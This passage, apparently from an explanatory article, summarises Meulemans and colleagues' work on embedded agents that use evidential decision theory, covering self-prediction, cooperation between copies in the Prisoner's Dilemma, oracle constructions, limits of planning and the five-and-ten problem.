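where λ runs over the universes and *w* is the agent's credence in each. These credences depend on *a*, so the agent treats its own act as evidence about which universe it lives in. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward according to these predictions, which makes it an expected utility maximiser in EDT's sense.

The central results assume that the agent initially assigns positive probability to the universe it lives in. Its predictions, including those about itself, then become accurate. When several such agents play a repeated game and can see each other's moves, they converge on what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. This is approximately a Nash equilibrium if the agents don't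 treat their own actions as evidence about the others. Agents that do can also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs given above and no concern for future rounds. Each starts with credence α that the other is a copy of itself, and otherwise thinks the other's policy is unrelated to its own. At first they may both defect. Let *m* be the probability that an unrelated player would have defected in every round so far. The credence that the other is a copy is then

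α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

Cooperating becomes the better choice once the credence exceeds one half. Suppose α is 20%. If *m* falls to 10%, the credence rises to about 71%, and both agents switch permanently to cooperation. But if 30% of unrelated players would defect forever, *m* can't fall below 30%, so the credence never exceeds about 45% and both agents always defect.

The result therefore depends on the agents' initial credences. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high α, because a universe with two copies of one program has a description about half as long as that of a universe with two different programs of similar complexity. They also prove that under the Solomonoff prior, a standard way of favouring simple hypotheses, an agent's policy is always informative about its environment. The proof doesn't show that this link is strong enough to produce cooperation in a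 given game.

An agent that treats its acts only as causes can also learn to cooperate if it has a strange enough belief. In another example, such an agent gives some credence to an environment that automatically copies whatever the agent does. This agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate, whereas the embedded agent correctly believes that the other player is probably a copy.

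It is hard to satisfy the requirement that the agent's hypotheses include the real universe, because that universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. Adding the agent's policy to its hypotheses changes its beliefs, which may change its policy again. Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways, though neither gives an agent that anyone could run. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. They prove that the new oracle exists, but it allows only a limited number of questions per action, and all the agents that use it must share the same initial credences.

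Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. They disprove a conjecture that, for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, such an agent improves indefinitely by learning to predict its own improved choices and then improving on those. For some choices of prior and environment, the agent never reaches the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though its hypotheses include the real universe. Agents that gradually plan further ahead do not have this problem.

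Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents have to learn what rewards their acts bring, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. Suppose an agent takes the five-dollar bill every day because it believes that taking the ten would be disastrous. It correctly predicts that it will take the five and get five dollars, so nothing it observes contradicts its beliefs. The theory requires the agent to give every act some positive probability, which avoids dividing by zero, but the agent's beliefs about the ten can still be wrong. An agent with broad enough hypotheses might try the ten out of curiosity, but not if it expects a bad enough result.
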